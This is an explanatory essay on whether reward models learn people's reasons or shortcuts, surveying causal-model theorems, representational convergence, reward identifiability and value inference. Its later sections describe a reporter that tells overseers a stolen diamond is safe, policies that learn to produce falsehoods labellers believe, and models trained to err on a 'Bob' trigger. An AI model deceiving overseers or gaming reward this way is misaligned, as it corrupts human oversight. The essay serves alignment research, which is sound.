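The shortcuts described so far became visible when something changed. A robot moved its spoon to a place the recordings almost never showed, or researchers tested short but accurate answers. This suggests that if a model kept agreeing with people through enough changes, it would have to share their reasons. Several theorems published since 2024 partly support this idea by showing that an agent that copes with enough changes must contain information about what causes what in its environment. They do not show that the agent uses this information as a person would. For a reward model, the environment also includes the person, so the model would have to learn the person's mistakes too.

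### What a robust agent must contain

A *causal model* describes which variables in a situation influence which others, and how strongly. It predicts what happens when someone changes a variable, whereas a correlation, such as the one between brake lights and braking, shows only that two things tend to occur together.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on these patients, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

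The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent earns a point for predicting which of two answers a labeller will choose, and this labeller chooses A with probability 0.8. An experimenter who doesn't know that figure announces that they will overwrite the choice with B with probability q. The chance of A is now 0.8(1 − q), so a good agent predicts A until q reaches 0.375 and B after that. The experimenter can calculate the original probability of A from this switching point, as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. They then rewrite answer A in a more confident tone and repeat the test. If the agent now switches at 0.444, the probability of A has risen to 0.9, so tone influences the choice. With enough such tests, the experimenter can recover every causal link that affects the agent's success, including links between variables the agent never observes.

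The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must decide well after changes to *every* variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of these changes.
- The agent knows which change has happened. (An agent that copes without being told would also meet this condition, since it could ignore the information.)
- The best decision depends on the environment, and the decision doesn't alter the variables that determine its success. Richens and Everitt expect that the second half of this condition could be dropped.

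The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on average success. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it falls only slightly short, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may lack weak causal links.

### When the environment is a judge

For a reward model, a good decision is one that matches the labeller's verdict. The relevant variables include the answer's accuracy and tone, whether the labeller checked the facts, how tired they were, and how trustworthy they found the writer. The theorem applies only if the model still matches the verdict after changes to each of these.

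Researchers can rewrite an answer or test a labeller at the end of a long day, but they can't increase a labeller's trust in a writer while holding everything else fixed. An ordinary reward model also receives only text, so it can't detect that the labeller is tired. Like a factorial experiment on a judge, tests that change only the text can show which qualities of an answer affect the verdict, but not the steps in between.

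Even full success under every change would not show how the model reasons, because the theorem applies to any agent, however it works. Suppose Block's team of programmers wrote down the best decision for every situation and every change, and a machine looked them up. The experimenter could recover a causal model from this machine's decisions too, although the machine does no causal reasoning. Richens and Everitt say the agent's decisions are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is weaker than saying the agent reasons with one.

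Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make this limit explicit in a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. They show that the agent's choices determine the probability P that an action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For a perfect agent and a P of 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 with 51 steps and 0.05 with 201. Richens and colleagues state that this proves the agent's choices encode a model of the world, but doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, because it only has to know which action is best. A reward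 model that scores one answer at a time is more like that agent than like a planner.

Later work weakens the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance, but notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

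Nayebi also shows that knowing the effects of every action isn't enough to determine what would have happened in the same case under a different action. For example, suppose half of all labellers choose answer A when its tone is plain, and half choose it when its tone is confident. Tone might affect nobody, or it might affect everybody, with half switching to A when the tone is confident and the other half switching away from it. A model could predict both percentages perfectly without containing any information about whether tone was a particular labeller's reason. Asking the same labellers about both versions would help, but preference datasets rarely include such repeated judgments.

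### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

Another argument for expecting shared reasons is that a hard enough task may have only a few solutions. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the *contravariance principle*. For networks of a given design, fewer parameter settings solve a harder task, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

Cao and Yamins draw their main evidence from vision. Networks trained only to recognise objects, and not on any brain data, predicted the activity of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys' brains. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that didn't correspond to the visual area in question all predicted it less well. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be close to a miracle if the networks and the brain had nothing important in common.

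They also list reasons why the principle might fail in particular cases. Brains face limits on energy and growth that networks do not. A task may also have several good solutions, of which evolution happened to find one, so a network that solves the task need not resemble the brain.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about pairs of networks with similar layouts. They call a layer in one network *weakly aligned* with a layer in the other if a linear formula, plus a constant, converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. The layers are *strongly aligned* if each unit in one matches a single unit in the other, apart from its scale. Weak alignment usually allows a unit in one network to correspond to a blend of, say, fifty units in the other. They prove that if two neighbouring layers are weakly aligned with their counterparts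 in the other network, and the task makes real use of every unit in the first layer, that layer must also be strongly aligned. They also prove that for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at all the earlier ones.

In these theorems, the difficulty of a task is the minimum number of units in a layer that any solution must use. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80% of the units must match. If the task needs at least five, only 5% are guaranteed to match.

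Reward models probably fall at the easy end of this scale. In the earlier example, a single cue, length, was enough for 95% label accuracy, so a very small part of a network could satisfy a developer who accepts 95%. Large networks are also far from minimal. When a task is too easy, the principle predicts differences like those among the copies of BERT, which scored within about a point of each other but handled word order in different ways. A harder test, with many pairs in which accuracy and length point in opposite directions, would rule out more of the wrong solutions. But however hard the test is, these theorems don't cover a labeller's brain and a reward model, because the two don't have similar layouts.

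### Do large models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues collected evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that large models are becoming more alike internally. They compared models by checking whether items that are close together in one model's internal activity are also close together in another's. More capable vision models resembled each other more. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, although one kind had learned from text and the other from pictures, but that similarity was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

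Yamins and Nayebi describe a similar trend for brains. In vision, hearing and language, models that do better at their task tend to predict brain activity better. Part of this match comes from the network's design, since even untrained networks often predict brain activity well above chance. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) disputes the interpretation, arguing that patterns of alignment across brain regions expose limits of such models.

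Models can become more like each other without becoming more like the people who label their data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of single words were much closer to each other than to rankings by a website's users. Large models learn to predict much the same internet text, so some of their similarity may come from that text and from the prediction task.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested more directly whether a human-like representation helps a model learn what people value. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, many of them morally questionable, and had people rate each action's morality from 0 to 100. They also collected human ratings of how similar the actions in each pair were, and similarity scores for the same pairs from a range of language models.

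Each simple learning agent used one model's similarity scores to guess how people would rate an action from the ratings of similar actions. If stealing candy earned a low rating, the agent would avoid actions scored as similar to it. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose an action and received a rating close to the human one. It then chose among 25 actions it had never tried, without further feedback. Agents whose similarity scores were closer to people's chose fewer immoral actions while learning and did better on the new actions.

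The researchers repeated this for ten qualities, including honesty and fairness. The pattern held in both phases for all of them except difficulty, where human-like similarity gave no significant benefit on new actions. The researchers suspect this is because people differ so much on what counts as difficult. When they replaced the human ratings with the number of characters in each description, human-like similarity was not the best basis for learning, so its advantage seems specific to human values.

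The language models in this experiment differed in many other ways, and the ones with human-like similarity scores may simply have been better models. In a separate simulation, Wynn and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with perfect similarity scores and corrupting them step by step. Performance fell as the corruption increased, and beyond a certain point the agent would have done better to learn about each action separately. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues later retrained vision models to match human judgments of similarity, and reported in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that this improved the models' performance on unfamiliar kinds of images.

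This is good evidence that a model that groups cases the way people do will also generalize from a few human verdicts to new cases more like people would. But similarity scores don't specify how a person reaches a verdict. Two people could agree that stealing candy resembles stealing a pen, one because both acts break a rule and the other because both hurt a shopkeeper. They could then disagree about taking candy that a shop has thrown away.

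### Equal fit, opposite advice

The theorems about robust agents require success after changes. Success in one unchanged environment guarantees much less, however complete it is. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and the system can't tell them apart. Kinds 1 and 4 naturally have healthy blood pressure. The system has learned the exact effect of both treatments on its usual patients, but two different causal models fit everything it has learned. The models disagree about patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure:

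| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, either model | 3, 4 (40%) | 1, 2, 4 (60%) |
| With the second drug, first model | 4 (20%) | 1, 3, 4, 5 (80%) |
| With the second drug, second model | 2, 3, 4, 5 (80%) | 1, 4 (40%) |

With either model, a system gives its usual patients treatment B. If those patients start taking the second drug, a system with the first model will keep giving B, while a system with the second model will switch to A. We could not tell which a system will do from its earlier decisions, however many we had recorded.

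Bellot and colleagues also derive a test for when past behaviour rules out some decisions in a new environment. Broadly, decisions are easier to rule out if the new condition was already common in the old environment. For example, if most of the usual patients had healthy blood pressure, we could learn a lot from their results about what happens when everyone has it.

### What comparisons leave open

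Preference data also don't determine how scores compare across prompts, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes none of the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If two poems written for one prompt score 7 and 5, and two proofs written for another score 12 and 10, subtracting 5 from both proofs' scores fits the data equally well. The change doesn't affect which answer a policy learns to write for a given prompt, but it matters if a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every training example that scores below 6.

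In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what different kinds of data would leave undetermined about the reward, even with infinite data. They study agents that act over many steps and earn a reward at each. Comparisons with some noise reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. A judge who always picks the better option makes the same choice whether it is better by 1 or by 10. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model makes more mistakes when the options are close, so the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. In the best case, where such a judge compares every possible fragment of behaviour, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen.

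An expert's demonstrations leave more uncertainty about the reward. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. The average reward is 1 if X and Y are each worth 1, if X is worth 2 and Y is worth 0, or if X is worth 100 and Y is worth −98. An expert who cares about the average would act the same way in all three cases. But if the action leads to X 90% of the time in a new environment, the averages become 1, 1.8 and 80.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be wrong by any amount wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones.

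Combining two kinds of data helps if they leave different things ambiguous, but Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. Collecting data in several environments therefore seems more promising. This agrees with Richens and Everitt, whose theorem also depends on seeing what an agent does when its environment changes. All of these results assume that people's choices follow the learner's model of them, which Skalse and colleagues note is unlikely to be exactly true.

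### Values or errors?

Even if researchers observed a person in every possible environment, one ambiguity would remain. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain a person's behaviour in two parts. A reward function, R, represents what the person wants. A *planner*, which includes any biases and mistakes, turns those wants into actions. Researchers can observe only the resulting behaviour.

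Suppose one labeller values three answers at 3, 1 and 0 and always chooses the most valuable one available. Another values them at −3, −1 and 0 and always chooses the least valuable. Both pick the first answer, or the second if the first is missing. A perfect maximiser of a reward function R and a perfect minimiser of −R make the same choice from any set of options, so observing more of their choices cannot distinguish them. But to help the second labeller according to those values, an assistant should supply the third answer.

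Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when faced with this kind of ambiguity, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner adds very little to the program, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

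Some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits, and another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. A realistic explanation has to specify the person's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A learner that prefers simpler explanations would therefore favor the absurd ones.

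### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly work out what others want and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set that a learner could start with.

We can rule out the minimiser with the very weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random. Asking people what they want helps too, but speech is also behaviour, so we must further assume that they usually mean what they say.

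Neither assumption settles the ordinary cases that matter for reward models. A labeller who picks the more confident of two answers may value confidence, or may value accuracy and mistake confidence for it. Either way, the labeller does better than chance. The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose the better answer more often than not and that their mistakes are random. A consistent mistake doesn't look random, so the reward model treats it as something people value.

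Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, used more realistic assumptions. They inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Suppose someone decides on Monday to have a salad on Friday, but then has chips instead. A learner that allows for this bias can conclude that the person prefers salad and gave in to temptation, because its designers decided that Monday's choice reflects the person's values better than Friday's does. The designers are probably right about many people, but the two choices alone don't show that they are.

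Another approach starts by assuming that people are nearly rational, then lets the learner adjust that assumption to fit their behaviour. A third treats apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the third approach assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they clearly don't.

People's views about which of their own choices are mistakes also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, according to evidence cited by Armstrong and Mindermann. So a developer can't ask labellers once which of their choices were errors and use the answers as the standard. But these views probably vary less for some kinds of error than for others. Nearly everyone, for example, would call it a mistake to choose an answer because it came first.

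### When people can't tell

In the cases so far, the labeller could recognise a mistake once someone pointed it out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, considers questions that people would get wrong even after examining all the evidence they have. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may well represent the theft internally, because that helps it predict the video, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

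The developers therefore train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* works out what the system's internal activity indicates about the diamond, and reports that.
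- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right about what happened. If a thief steals the diamond and fools people with a picture of it, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

If people answer every training question correctly, training doesn't distinguish between the direct translator and the human simulator. If they make mistakes, it wrongly favours the human simulator. Suppose the camera fools the labellers on 20 of 1,000 training questions. The direct translator then agrees with the labels 98% of the time, and the human simulator agrees 100% of the time. Better-informed labellers would make fewer mistakes, but a reporter could then learn to simulate those labellers instead.

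Christiano and colleagues considered favoring simple or fast reporters, since simulating a person seems difficult. They found possible counterexamples to both approaches. If the system's picture of the world differs greatly from ours, translating it into human terms could be harder than predicting what a person would say.

Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a reporter that matched people's answers after every possible change, including changes designed to fool them, would have learned an excellent causal model of human belief, making it a human simulator. The direct translator would fail that test because it would disagree with people whenever they were wrong. Requiring agreement in more situations helps eliminate shortcuts such as length only if people's answers in those situations are right.

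Some evidence suggests that the right answer can be recovered from a model that gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. Probes trained on text without Bob could often still read the right answer from a model's internal activity when Bob was present, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. The researchers knew the right answers and could check the probes, but developers facing questions that no one can answer would have to trust that a probe still worked.

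### Copying people or tracking the truth

Whether a reward model should copy human reasoning, including its errors, depends partly on the question. If a user asks for a poem they will enjoy, their response determines how good the poem is for that purpose. If they ask whether a program has a security flaw, the correct answer depends on the program, and a typical labeller's opinion is only evidence about it.

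The best argument for copying people even on factual questions is that departures from human judgment are hard to interpret. When a reward model's score differs from every labeller's judgment, the score may reflect something they missed or it may be wrong, and the labellers can't easily tell which. People also have long experience of human mistakes and have developed practices such as second opinions and code review to catch them. Unfamiliar faults in a model could get past those checks.

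However, optimisation makes copied errors more harmful than the originals. A labeller who sometimes believes a confident falsehood does limited damage. But a policy trained against an exact copy of that labeller gets more reward whenever it produces a falsehood the labeller would believe, so it may learn to produce them. The averaging that makes bootstrapping work doesn't prevent this, because the policy exploits the errors that remain after averaging.

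Many requests mix the two kinds of question. A medical answer, for example, gives a correct or incorrect dose in a manner that may or may not suit the patient. A developer could check the dose against a reference and leave the manner to labellers. Deciding which parts to leave to labellers requires a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Almost nobody would defend a labeller's preference for the wrong dose, but people would disagree about whether it is a mistake or a kindness to prefer an answer that leaves out a frightening but unlikely complication.
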